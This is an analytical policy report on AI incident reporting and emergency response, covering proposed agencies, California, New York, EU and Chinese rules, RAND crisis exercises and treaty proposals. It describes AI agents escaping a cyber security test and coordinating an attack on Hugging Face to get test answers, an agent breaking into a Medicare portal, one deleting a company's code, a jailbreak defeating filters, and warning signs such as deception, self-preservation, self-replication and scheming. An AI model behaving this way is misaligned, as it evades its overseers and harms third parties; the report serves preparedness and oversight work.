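The developer would have to notify the agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, through an emergency phone line or an inbox that staff monitor day and night. The report would describe the events leading up to the incident, its effects, and the developer's response. By comparison, American nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity, and laboratories have 24 hours. Airlines must report an accident immediately.

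If the danger is ongoing, the agency would coordinate containment with other agencies and the affected companies. Ortega's best precedent is 11 September 2001, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed American airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. The FAA could order aircraft to land, but Ortega doesn't say whether his agency could order a developer to suspend a model during an attack.

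The agency's clearest powers would apply after an incident, when it could demand documents, logs and access to the model to find the cause, then require every relevant developer to strengthen its security. Nuclear regulators similarly began research on fire safety after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and issued new rules in 1980, and the FAA required reinforced cockpit doors after the September 11 attacks in 2001.

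In aviation, however, one body investigates accidents and another, the FAA, writes the rules. Ortega would give both jobs to a single agency, and engineers may speak less freely to an investigator who can impose new duties on their employer. Splitting the jobs would slow the process somewhat but might produce more honest answers. Either way, the agency would need people who can analyse a model's safeguards in detail, and Ortega does not say where it would find them.

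### A phishing attack on the electricity grid

Ortega illustrates the regime with a hypothetical attacker who uses an AI model to write convincing personal emails to electricity grid staff, presumably to take down the grid. In his outline, the developer reports the incident after six hours and the investigation starts 20 days later. The other times below are made up.

At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the developer's security team discovers what the attacker has been doing. In its national security case, the company had acknowledged that the model could help with a cyber attack but claimed that its safeguards were robust against jailbreaks. The emails weaken that claim, so the discovery counts as an incident. The team blocks the attacker's devices and works out what it can about the attacker's identity and plans.

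At 3 p.m. it calls the agency. By 4 p.m., the duty officer has warned the grid companies, which check whether anyone has opened the emails and whether the attack has begun. The police receive the attacker's internet addresses that evening.

Twenty days later, investigators obtain the full record of the attacker's requests and the model's answers. They find a new jailbreak that defeated the filter that screened both. The agency turns the jailbreak into a set of tests that all developers must run before releasing a model. Developers that had never considered phishing must add it to their cases.

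The 24-hour limit runs from discovery, which in this example happened at nine o'clock. Ortega doesn't specify how actively a developer must look for problems, so if the team had found the emails three weeks later, it could have met every deadline while the grid was down. The wait before the investigation is also risky, because the same jailbreak may work on other companies' models. The agency should probably warn the other developers on the first day, even if it doesn't yet understand the cause.

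### The wider British proposal of 2024

*AI incident reporting*, which Shaffer Shane wrote before CLTR's plan for emergency powers, proposed a much broader reporting system for Britain. News outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, and he wanted the technology department to learn about new kinds of harm through a proper reporting process instead of from the news.

Shaffer Shane's examples include a public body that wrongly stops someone's benefits because of an AI error, and a chatbot that encouraged a Belgian man to end his life in 2023. Ortega's agency would not receive reports of either, or of a real case cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), in which an AI agent accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Shaffer Shane's and Ortega's proposals both cover the use of AI to develop biological weapons.

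He recommended three steps. The government would begin by reporting incidents in its own use of AI, perhaps by extending an existing transparency standard for public-sector algorithms. It would ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were. The department would then build up staff to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a trial database.

These steps would cost little and could start without a new law, but none would require developers to report an incident within a day. The broad system suits harms that officials can detect only after seeing many similar cases, such as benefits being wrongly stopped, while Ortega's suits urgent cases like the substation example. A country could run both if it kept urgent reports separate from complaints. AI developers in Britain still have no general duty to report incidents.

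### What the law now requires

Several governments have gone further than Britain. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws requiring incident reporting for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 was the first such law in the United States. The European Union also requires incident reporting under its AI Act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
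|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | More than 10^26 operations in training | Similar to California | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| **Deadline** | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; between 2 and 15 days under a voluntary code |
| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, any appropriate authority | A new office in the financial regulator | The Commission's AI Office |
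| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |

The definition matters more than the deadline. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

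- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

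Only the last of these can apply before serious harm has been done. If a foreign state copies a model's weights and does nothing with them for a year, the developer has nothing to report in that time. Under Ortega's regime, the developer would have to report the theft within a day if its case had claimed the weights were secure. The European code gives developers five days to report a theft of weights, whether or not it has injured anyone.

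### The Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools, soon provided a real case to which the Californian definition could be applied. OpenAI's escaped models carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, KQED reported. They were trying to get the answers to a cyber security test that OpenAI had set them. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

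At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The Institute for Law & AI, which studies AI regulation, considered the Californian, New York and Illinois laws and thought it "far from clear" whether the attack had to be reported. The doubt is probably about the fourth kind of incident. Nobody died, but the agents broke out of a test and organised themselves on a message board, which might well count as evading their developer's controls. It is harder to say whether they deceived OpenAI in doing so.

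Later that month OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, as well as conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose confidential information. This would fill the gap that the attack revealed, but not the one for stolen weights. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, thought Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed Wiener's broader 2024 bill.

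Ortega's regime might have covered the attack, but partly by luck. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was apparently already public, and the attack would have weakened any claim that the model could not break into a company unaided. If OpenAI had been using only the unreleased model, the regime would not have applied.

### "Reporting is not response"

Even a perfect incident report must reach someone who can act on it. The Future Society objects that "reporting is not response", and is working with federal and state officials and their European counterparts to test how well existing AI laws would work in a national security crisis.

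California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the reports that developers send, and lets it pass them to other parts of the state or federal government. The law doesn't let the office order a developer to suspend a model. The office has experience with emergencies because it runs the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. But an urgent report, due within 24 hours, may go instead to an "appropriate" police force or safety agency. The developer has to choose which one, so a county sheriff could receive the first warning of an AI-designed pathogen.

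In December 2025 The Future Society gathered 36 experts from 12 countries for a closed session in London. Its *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) sets out the ideas that drew notable support, though not consensus. Many organisations had untested response plans. The AI safety institutes had technical skill but could not enforce anything, and the regulators who could lacked that skill.

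Proposals from the session include emergency powers with explicit triggers and named leaders, joint exercises for companies and officials, and a duty on major developers to demonstrate, before releasing a high-risk system, that they can respond to an emergency. Developers would also install "circuit breakers" that automatically halt a system when it crosses a set limit, as stock exchanges halt trading in a panic. Circuit breakers seem especially useful because software can do a lot of damage before people work out whom to contact.

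One reason so little of this exists may be financial. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha argues that companies and governments underinvest in preparing a joint response because whoever prepares it bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. Mengesha suggests advance commitments, shared procedures and a permanent place to coordinate, all borrowed from nuclear safety and pandemic planning.

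Supporters of reporting laws can reply that they never meant reports to be enough on their own. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policies. The Future Society accepts this purpose too. It has called for a national incident database, which the Federation of American Scientists and a Stanford institute have also supported, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). The Future Society's objection applies more to the laws that governments have passed than to Ortega's proposal, which gives his agency a role in containment.

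### Companies that stay silent

A company that reports an incident risks bad publicity, lawsuits and closer scrutiny, while officials may never find out about an incident it keeps quiet. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news stories, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The $1 million fine is a weak deterrent because it applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it is less than 0.2% of even the smallest one's annual revenue. The European maximum is at least 15 times as large as a share of revenue.

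Tips depend on employees feeling safe to speak. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed who is protected. The final text covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude an engineer in another role who notices a problem. California's general law still protects employees who report a breach of the law, and according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, failing to report an incident is such a breach. But the engineer would first have to know that the event met the legal definition of an incident, which even specialists could not settle in the Hugging Face case.

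Larger fines might help, but they could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, since the reporting deadline runs only from discovery. The London session therefore favoured compulsory reports of severe incidents, voluntary channels for near misses, and protection from competition law for companies that share safety information with each other. Ortega would make reporting near misses compulsory as well. The nuclear and aviation examples support his position, but regulators in those industries also send inspectors, who can find what an operator has left out of its reports.

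### Secrecy and the cost to firms

Incident reports can contain trade secrets or instructions for repeating an attack. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an annual summary with the names removed. This secrecy should make companies more candid, but it will also make it hard for outsiders to judge whether the system works. Readers may still be able to identify the companies in the summary, because so few are large enough to be covered.

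Secrecy does more harm when it keeps a warning from the people in danger. Under SB 53, the state may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the law does not list the company under attack or foreign governments as recipients. Even if the Medicare breach had met California's definition and OpenAI had reported it at once, the Australian government would have learned of it only if the US government or OpenAI had passed on the news.

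The burden on firms looks modest so far. California's threshold spares smaller companies most of the duties, and the required report is a short, plain statement of what happened. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market Reason Foundation, praises the state for choosing disclosure over technical requirements or approval before release. Ortega's regime would be more burdensome because a developer would need evidence for every claim in its case. He argues that the burden would stay small for harmless models and grow only as models became dangerous, though most of the leading models would now count as dangerous.

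Companies have a fairer complaint about duplication. A developer whose model causes deaths in several places may have to meet different deadlines and definitions in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels while its engineers are trying to stop the model. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, but no such rule exists yet. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a single federal law that would incorporate the state laws and override them (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). One national hotline would be simpler in an emergency. But if Congress copied California's definition unchanged, an attack like the one on Hugging Face could again go unreported.

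## Loss of control: RAND's emergency planning and crisis exercises

Reporting an incident quickly helps only if the official who receives the report knows what to do next. Knowing what to do would be hardest if a developer reported that it could no longer stop its model. In July 2025 the American research organisation RAND published advice on preparing for such an emergency. That year it also ran exercises in which groups of officials and analysts acted one out. Two papers from March 2026 propose that countries and companies decide parts of their response in advance.

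RAND is a non-profit that began by advising the US Air Force after the Second World War, and it still does much of its research for the federal government. It peer-reviews its reports and says they don't necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients or sponsors. The government work probably makes it easier for RAND to bring serving officials together, and it also means RAND often advises its own clients.

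### Warning signs and thresholds

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition is broader than the International AI Safety Report's, because an emergency can begin while people still have a fair chance of regaining control, when a response would do the most good.

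The phrase "potentially catastrophic" is hard to apply. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was autonomous, and nobody was adequately constraining it, but it did little damage. One official might consider this a minor breach because the agent read only a few files, while another might consider it potentially catastrophic because of what the same agent could have done on a hospital's server. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition and a set of criteria for detection, which would at least settle such arguments before the next case.

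They list three warning signs that researchers have already seen in advanced models: deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. A model might mislead its testers, try to avoid being switched off, or copy itself to other machines. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed seven indicators in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, including scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend, and manipulating human operators. Developers can use such signs to identify a model that needs close watching. A duty officer also needs signs that an emergency has begun, such as a copy of the model running on a server that nobody at the company rented.

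Detection now depends mostly on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with few outside checks. Somani and colleagues want standard tests, more information sharing and some tracking of computing resources. Tracking could be valuable because an escaped model would need computing hardware to run on. But according to The Future Society, no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

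Developers' safety frameworks differ on how to escalate a risk, and no clear threshold marks when a loss-of-control incident becomes a public emergency. An engineer who sees a model behaving strangely at night could pause the run, wake the head of security or call the government. Somani and colleagues want developers to write down the escalation steps and train staff to follow them. They also want governments to set up channels for whistleblowers and consider making incident reports compulsory.

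Somani and colleagues say that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and that containment may fail altogether if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They ask developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures and to do more research. They are firmer that governments should help protect model weights and the techniques used to train them, and that developers should have evidence that a system is safe. Because containment is so uncertain, the earlier steps matter most, and a government should probably fund the detection of escaped models before spending heavily on a response team.

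### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND calls its series of crisis exercises "Infinite Potential". Girven, a member of the team, reported that it had run 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the total in the hundreds. A session lasts two hours, needs no preparation and usually has 10 to 16 players. The scenarios are set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

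*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four sessions that began in spring 2025. Players took the roles of the Principals Committee, the cabinet members who advise the president in a security crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

RAND's figures for the four sessions add up to 50 players. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including seven at the most senior level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth session had worked in government, compared with one of the 12 players in the third.

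RAND paid for the work from its own income and from gifts by donors including Open Philanthropy, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Several of these donors also fund other work on catastrophic AI risk, so they would probably have found the scenario plausible. RAND says that donors do not influence its findings.

In the first round of the exercise, a cyber attack has taken over driverless cars, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Reports of similar attacks are coming in from around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible.

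All four groups tried to work out who was behind the attack, because almost all their other decisions depended on the answer. If China had launched it, players considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, for instance against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks, which a president could hardly request while mobilising against China.

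The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame. They settled on strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Every group wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but players again got stuck on how to do it. They didn't know which systems those were or whether the government could organise a shutdown on that scale. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, but its headings, such as energy, are too broad to help much in deciding what to shut down first. RAND's list of invitees included people from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies, but not from Homeland Security, whose staff might have been able to answer some of these questions.

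The British "kill switch" clause would have given a minister the legal power to shut down data centres and a secure line to each one. It would not have solved the players' problem, because the minister would still have needed to know which data centre to contact.

In the second round, a week later, investigators confirm that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They have no known motive and don't communicate.

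Every group now wanted to attack the agents, but none was sure how. Ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using military weapons. The players also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing that diplomats had opened before the crisis. In one session, players realised they were relying on phone and data networks that the agents had probably compromised.

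Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians should help, perhaps by destroying machines that could be dangerous. Others feared that vigilantes would smash equipment the country needed to recover. They agreed only that the government would need a clear message either way.

Many players concluded that a response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread that far. They prioritised three things the government could build beforehand: a team able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, infrastructure that can survive an attack, and a detailed response plan.

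### Other scenarios and the role of companies

Players in RAND's other exercises also asked for measures that would be useful even without an AI emergency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 people about a pandemic that begins when someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus. Players disagreed over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the groups trying to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance, which would help just as much in a natural epidemic. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 games about economic disruption, which the Canadian plan raises as a danger but does not work out in detail.

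In the Robot Insurgency sessions, companies would have had to carry out most of what the players wanted. Private firms run many of the networks and power stations, foreign firms made some of the robots, and most experts on advanced models work for the developers. Officials can't build relationships with these companies during an attack, so they need standing contacts at each important one and an understanding of what it will do when they call.

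Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, looked at this from the companies' side, using interviews, earlier research and five RAND exercises. They suggest that frontier developers and cloud providers should have staff dedicated to AI risk and formal ways to raise an alarm. A smaller firm could start by making one executive responsible, listing where it uses AI and giving staff a way to override it in important decisions. The list may be the most useful step, because a hospital that doesn't know which of its systems depend on AI can't tell anyone what to disconnect. Cibralic and colleagues also want unions, charities and community groups to plan for job losses and to give the public reliable information.

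Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, reported that leading AI developers were also running war games, apparently to prepare for a political revolt against their products after an AI disaster. A joint exercise on preventing or limiting such a disaster would do more for the public.

### What an exercise can show

An exercise is a good way to expose gaps. When experienced officials ask for a list of vulnerable systems and nobody knows where to find one, somebody should check whether it exists. But this is weaker evidence of a gap than it seems, because a department that wasn't invited may have a plan.

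Showing that a government is ready is much harder. The Robot Insurgency players talked about shutting systems down, but they didn't have to call a power company or find out how long its engineers would take to answer. A drill that included those calls would be a better test, but a good result would still apply only to that scenario and those people.

The scenario also strongly influences the findings. RAND deliberately emphasised loss of control, and the second round opens with AI agents already everywhere. Players told this will naturally say that the government should have prepared earlier. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness", and the players' answer doesn't show how likely such an attack is, or whether ministers should spend their next million on preparing for AI agents or for floods.

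Smith and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and they changed small details of the scenario between sessions. They have proposed a more informative version of the exercise, in which some groups would get capabilities that players asked for, such as a fast way to identify the attacker. Congress would have a reason to pay for that capability if those groups made better decisions than the others, and could spend the money on backup systems if they didn't.

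Officials also have to act on what they learn. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that they had often failed to do so after Britain's 2016 pandemic exercises.

### Chatham House and the treaty in the drawer

Every Robot Insurgency group wanted international cooperation at short notice. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that it may take a crisis to make binding global rules possible. They think the United States has no incentive to limit its AI industry by treaty, China can't accept outside inspection of its models, and middle powers fear losing access to the technology. A disaster might change those calculations, but only briefly, so they argue that governments should have the text of an agreement ready.

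Chatham House calls these "off-the-shelf" agreements. Diplomats would first agree on the purpose, wording and main obligations, and on which existing bodies would enforce them. They would write the agreement in sections, so that governments could use the part on biological weapons, say, without the part on financial markets. Countries could support a draft without promising to sign it, which would let them postpone the hardest questions about sovereignty and who pays.

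The example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which countries agreed to phase down a group of refrigerant gases called HFCs. American officials had a draft ready years before enough governments would accept it. This shows that a draft can still be used years after it is written, but the Kigali agreement was not prompted by a sudden disaster, and countries had a long time to negotiate it.

The Chernobyl disaster, which Wilkinson and colleagues also cite, fits their argument better. Within five months of the explosion in April 1986, governments had adopted one convention on early warning of a nuclear accident and another on emergency assistance. They worked largely from guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued in 1984 and 1985, which had been optional and had received little attention from most governments before the accident.

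Chatham House also proposes that national governments give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, that allied countries form joint teams of technical experts, and that leaders set up confidential channels like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Each government would have emergency powers that take effect automatically when events meet preset conditions. Courts and the public would oversee these powers.

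The automatic trigger is the riskiest of these. It would stop ministers from hesitating, but the facts in a cyber attack are often unclear. Days after the November attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, investigators had only indirect evidence that AI was involved. A trigger that required proof would have activated too late, and one that required only suspicion could give ministers emergency powers by mistake. It would be safer if the trigger only led to a meeting where ministers decided whether to use the powers.

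RAND's exercises raise the more basic doubt that a crisis might make agreement less likely, at least until everyone accepts the same account of what happened. In the first round, players who suspected China focused on Taiwan, not on a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues recognize this danger and recommend joint investigations so that countries can publish a shared finding. They also admit that past crises have not reliably produced good rules.

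Britain's experience in November gives the proposal some support. The attack on the benefits department helped prompt Andy Burnham to call for an international "Manchester Compact", but the summit is a year away. If he had already had an agreed draft, he could have started by asking other leaders to sign it.

### A register of emergency plans

Mengesha thinks countries and companies can start joint planning on a smaller scale. He proposes a register of what each important organisation would do in a given emergency. An independent panel would write the scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would run the register and look for gaps and contradictions in the plans. The scenarios could be widely available, while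 only the authority and the organisations involved saw the plans.

Suppose one scenario is a model that has copied itself out of its developer's network. The cloud company plans to suspend the relevant accounts within an hour of a call from the developer, but the developer plans to spend a day confirming the escape before it calls anyone. Each plan looks sensible alone, but an official comparing them could see in an afternoon that together they give the model up to 25 hours.

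The authority would also update the register's scenarios after every drill and real incident, and organisations would have to explain the reasoning behind their plans. After an incident, investigators could then see whether a company had followed a bad plan or ignored a good one. Mengesha compares this with nuclear safety, where a standard accident scale means that countries don't have to argue about terms during an accident.

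Mengesha supports the case for openness with experiments on climate cooperation. Players in these games contribute to a common fund and suffer a shared loss if they don't collect enough. When they don't know where the danger point lies, they contribute too little, even if they would all prefer to cooperate. Mengesha thinks that showing organisations one another's plans would make them more confident that others will act. That is plausible, but a register can only reduce uncertainty about other people's behaviour, not about how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous.

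To make the promises credible, Mengesha suggests that organisations with good plans could get easier access to government contracts or public computing power. They might also deposit money and lose it if they failed to act when their own conditions were met. The deposit would have to be very large to influence a frontier developer, because switching off its main product for a day could lose it more in sales than most regulators would be willing to require as a deposit.

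Mengesha acknowledges that the register could fail. Companies might file impressive plans that they have no ability or intention to carry out, or lobby to keep awkward scenarios off the list. Officials might treat a full set of plans as proof that the country is prepared. He still argues that starting with an imperfect register is better than waiting for a perfect one, and that it could begin in one country or industry with willing participants and regular exercises.

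### Will calm decisions hold in a crisis?

All these proposals work only if decisions made in advance are useful in an emergency. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* says this most plainly, arguing that tools and plans for a crisis "must be developed long before that crisis arrives". This is clearly true of equipment, since nobody can install backup communications after the network has failed. It is less clear that a leader will keep a promise once doing so requires real sacrifice.

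The 2008 financial crisis is a useful test because officials had a plan. In April that year, US Treasury staff wrote a memo, known as "Break the Glass", on how to rescue the banks if the crisis got worse. It favoured buying troubled mortgage assets and listed other options, including putting money directly into banks. Congress approved a rescue fund in early October on the understanding that the Treasury would mainly buy assets. Less than two weeks later, the Treasury announced it would buy shares in banks instead.

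The preferred policy did not survive, but the preparation still helped because the officials already understood the alternatives. The same would probably be true of AI. A list of ways to restrict a model, with the side effects of each, would still be useful in an emergency the planners did not expect. A rule requiring a minister to shut the model down could be useless or harmful there, and the minister would be under great pressure to ignore it.

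Agreements between rivals look more fragile. Gruetzemacher (2024) drew lessons from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of AI. International agreements were common in these games, but so were challenges to their robustness, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of events. Games are weak evidence about real governments, for the reasons above, but these games give no reason to assume that an agreement signed in calm times will hold.

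Chatham House accepts that using a prepared agreement would depend on "political will in the moment". Mengesha likewise notes that countries have formally promised more under the international rules on epidemics than they are able to carry out. Both proposals are therefore more convincing as ways to save time than as ways to bind anyone, though saving time matters a good deal if an AI agent can do its damage within hours.

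### Have governments taken this up?

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyber attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, helped to develop the exercises.

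In May 2026, RAND and the Sunnylands foundation held a three-day retreat in California for senior security officials from six US federal agencies, congressional staff and people from leading AI laboratories. According to Sunnylands (2026), it included a "cyber surprise" exercise. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu together with experts from RAND and other organisations to discuss which government actions would be useful however AI developed. The Canadian government and CIGI co-hosted a workshop on extreme scenarios in 2025.

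Most of these events concerned cyber attacks or general strategy. Apart from the Robot Insurgency sessions and one of the Canadian scenarios, there is little public evidence that officials have rehearsed a loss of control. A think tank organised or co-hosted nearly all of the events, which is different from a government testing its own emergency plan with the people who would have to carry it out.

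Only some of the recommended measures are in place. California, New York and the European Union now require incident reports, as Somani and colleagues suggested governments consider, but lawmakers in all three had started work before RAND published its advice. Developers and governments still have no common threshold for declaring a loss-of-control emergency.

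## China: expert proposals and the national emergency plan

In September 2024, Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan, three of China's best-connected AI experts, joined foreign colleagues in asking governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness. Less than six months later, the Chinese leadership added AI to its national emergency plan. Grundy and Sadler cited this as an example for Australia to follow. China has more written provisions for AI emergencies than most countries, but its general plan mentions AI only once, and its detailed guide for companies mostly covers forbidden content, data leaks and hacking.

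### The Venice statement

The experts met in Venice for three days as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, convened the meeting with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. In their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the participants asked states to cooperate on emergency preparedness, assurance that models are safe, and independent research into verification.

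They thought that highly capable AI was likely within decades and possible at any moment, so preparations couldn't wait for agreement on when it would arrive. The meeting's hosts describe the plan in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Each country's AI safety authority would make agreements with the others on registering models, disclosing information about them and reporting incidents. The agreements would also cover contingency plans and "tripwires", warning signs chosen in advance that oblige somebody to act.

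Before releasing a model above a set capability level, a developer would have to make a high-confidence case that the model was safe, and independent auditors would check the case. The verification research would look for ways for a state to confirm what another state or a company said about its AI. Without such methods, a tripwire agreement between China and the United States would be fragile, because neither is likely to trust the other's claim that a laboratory has stopped work.

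### One line in the national plan

The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, released the National Emergency Response Plan on 25 February 2025, replacing one from 2005. Xinhua, the state news agency, published the text in its announcement, *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*. The plan requires officials to monitor AI, along with earthquakes, infectious diseases and unusual movements in financial markets.

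In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) take the national emergency plan's listing of AI *anquan* as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. That reading calls for caution because the list also includes road traffic and plant pests. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the term could equally refer to a leak of chatbot records or a model that nobody can switch off. The entry still requires officials to look for early signs of trouble, share what they find and propose warnings.

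The parts of the plan about running a response don't mention AI. They sort emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to public order. Accidents include cyber, data and information security incidents, and the Party's central cyberspace office coordinates the response to these. Officials would therefore probably treat an AI emergency as a cyber emergency, as Grundy and Sadler expected Australian officials to do.

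The national emergency plan has four colour-coded warning levels, from blue up to red. After a warning, the authorities may seal off areas and suspend business, production and transport in accordance with the law, and in an emergency they may requisition property. These powers would presumably let them close a data centre without the special clause that Alex Sobel wanted in Britain. The plan provides for compensation to owners of requisitioned property but not for a court hearing or a vote in the legislature, so its checks are weaker than those in Sobel's clause.

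Some of the plan's general rules suit AI well. Officials must immediately report an event that could grow into a major emergency, whatever its grade at the time. They should also decisively raise the level of response to extreme events that are improbable but very dangerous. Both rules would help if a developer reported that its model had copied itself to a few unknown servers but had not yet done any damage.

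The chain of command suits AI less well, because the province where a major emergency happens normally takes charge. Suppose a company in Hangzhou runs a model on servers in Inner Mongolia, and the model harms people in Guangdong. Three provinces could try to take charge, or each could wait for another to act. The plan lets a higher authority take over, but someone would first have to notice that the three provinces were dealing with the same emergency.

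The plan leaves operational detail to specialised plans for each type of emergency, which the responsible departments must rehearse regularly. No specialised plan for AI appears to be public. Soon after the plan's release, *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from the Chinese social enterprise Concordia AI, noted that more detailed measures for frontier AI "remain to be seen".

### The guide for AI companies

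The most detailed public instructions come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It gave the public about two weeks in December 2024 to comment on a draft emergency guide, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*. It issued the final version in September 2025.

MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reported that the guide has ten categories of incident, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyber attacks. A company grades each incident by the importance of the affected service and data, the business losses and the harm to society. The draft's four grades were general, moderate, severe and particularly severe, and the national plan grades floods and epidemics in much the same way. Werner's *China’s New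 AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (2024) suggested that a Grade 1 incident, the most serious, might involve a manipulated model or harmful content that disrupts public safety.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *China* entry on the final text, companies should immediately report incidents at "Level 3 and above" and can report the rest routinely. If Level 1 is still the most serious, companies should immediately report all incidents except those at the lowest level.

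In advance, a company should write a response plan for each type and level of incident, form and train a response team, and hold drills. It should also keep libraries of keywords and strengthen its defences against hackers. While the service runs, the company monitors it with automatic alerts. The guide recommends watching both users' requests and the model's answers in real time. When an incident occurs, the team assesses it, activates the right plan, investigates, fixes the problem and tests the service. Afterwards it reviews the incident and uses simulations to improve.

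The keyword libraries suggest that the guide's main purpose is content control. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) describes the guide that way in its title, but notes that it also covers cyber attacks. According to Werner, one of the draft's sample cases was an AI system that gave misleading medical information.

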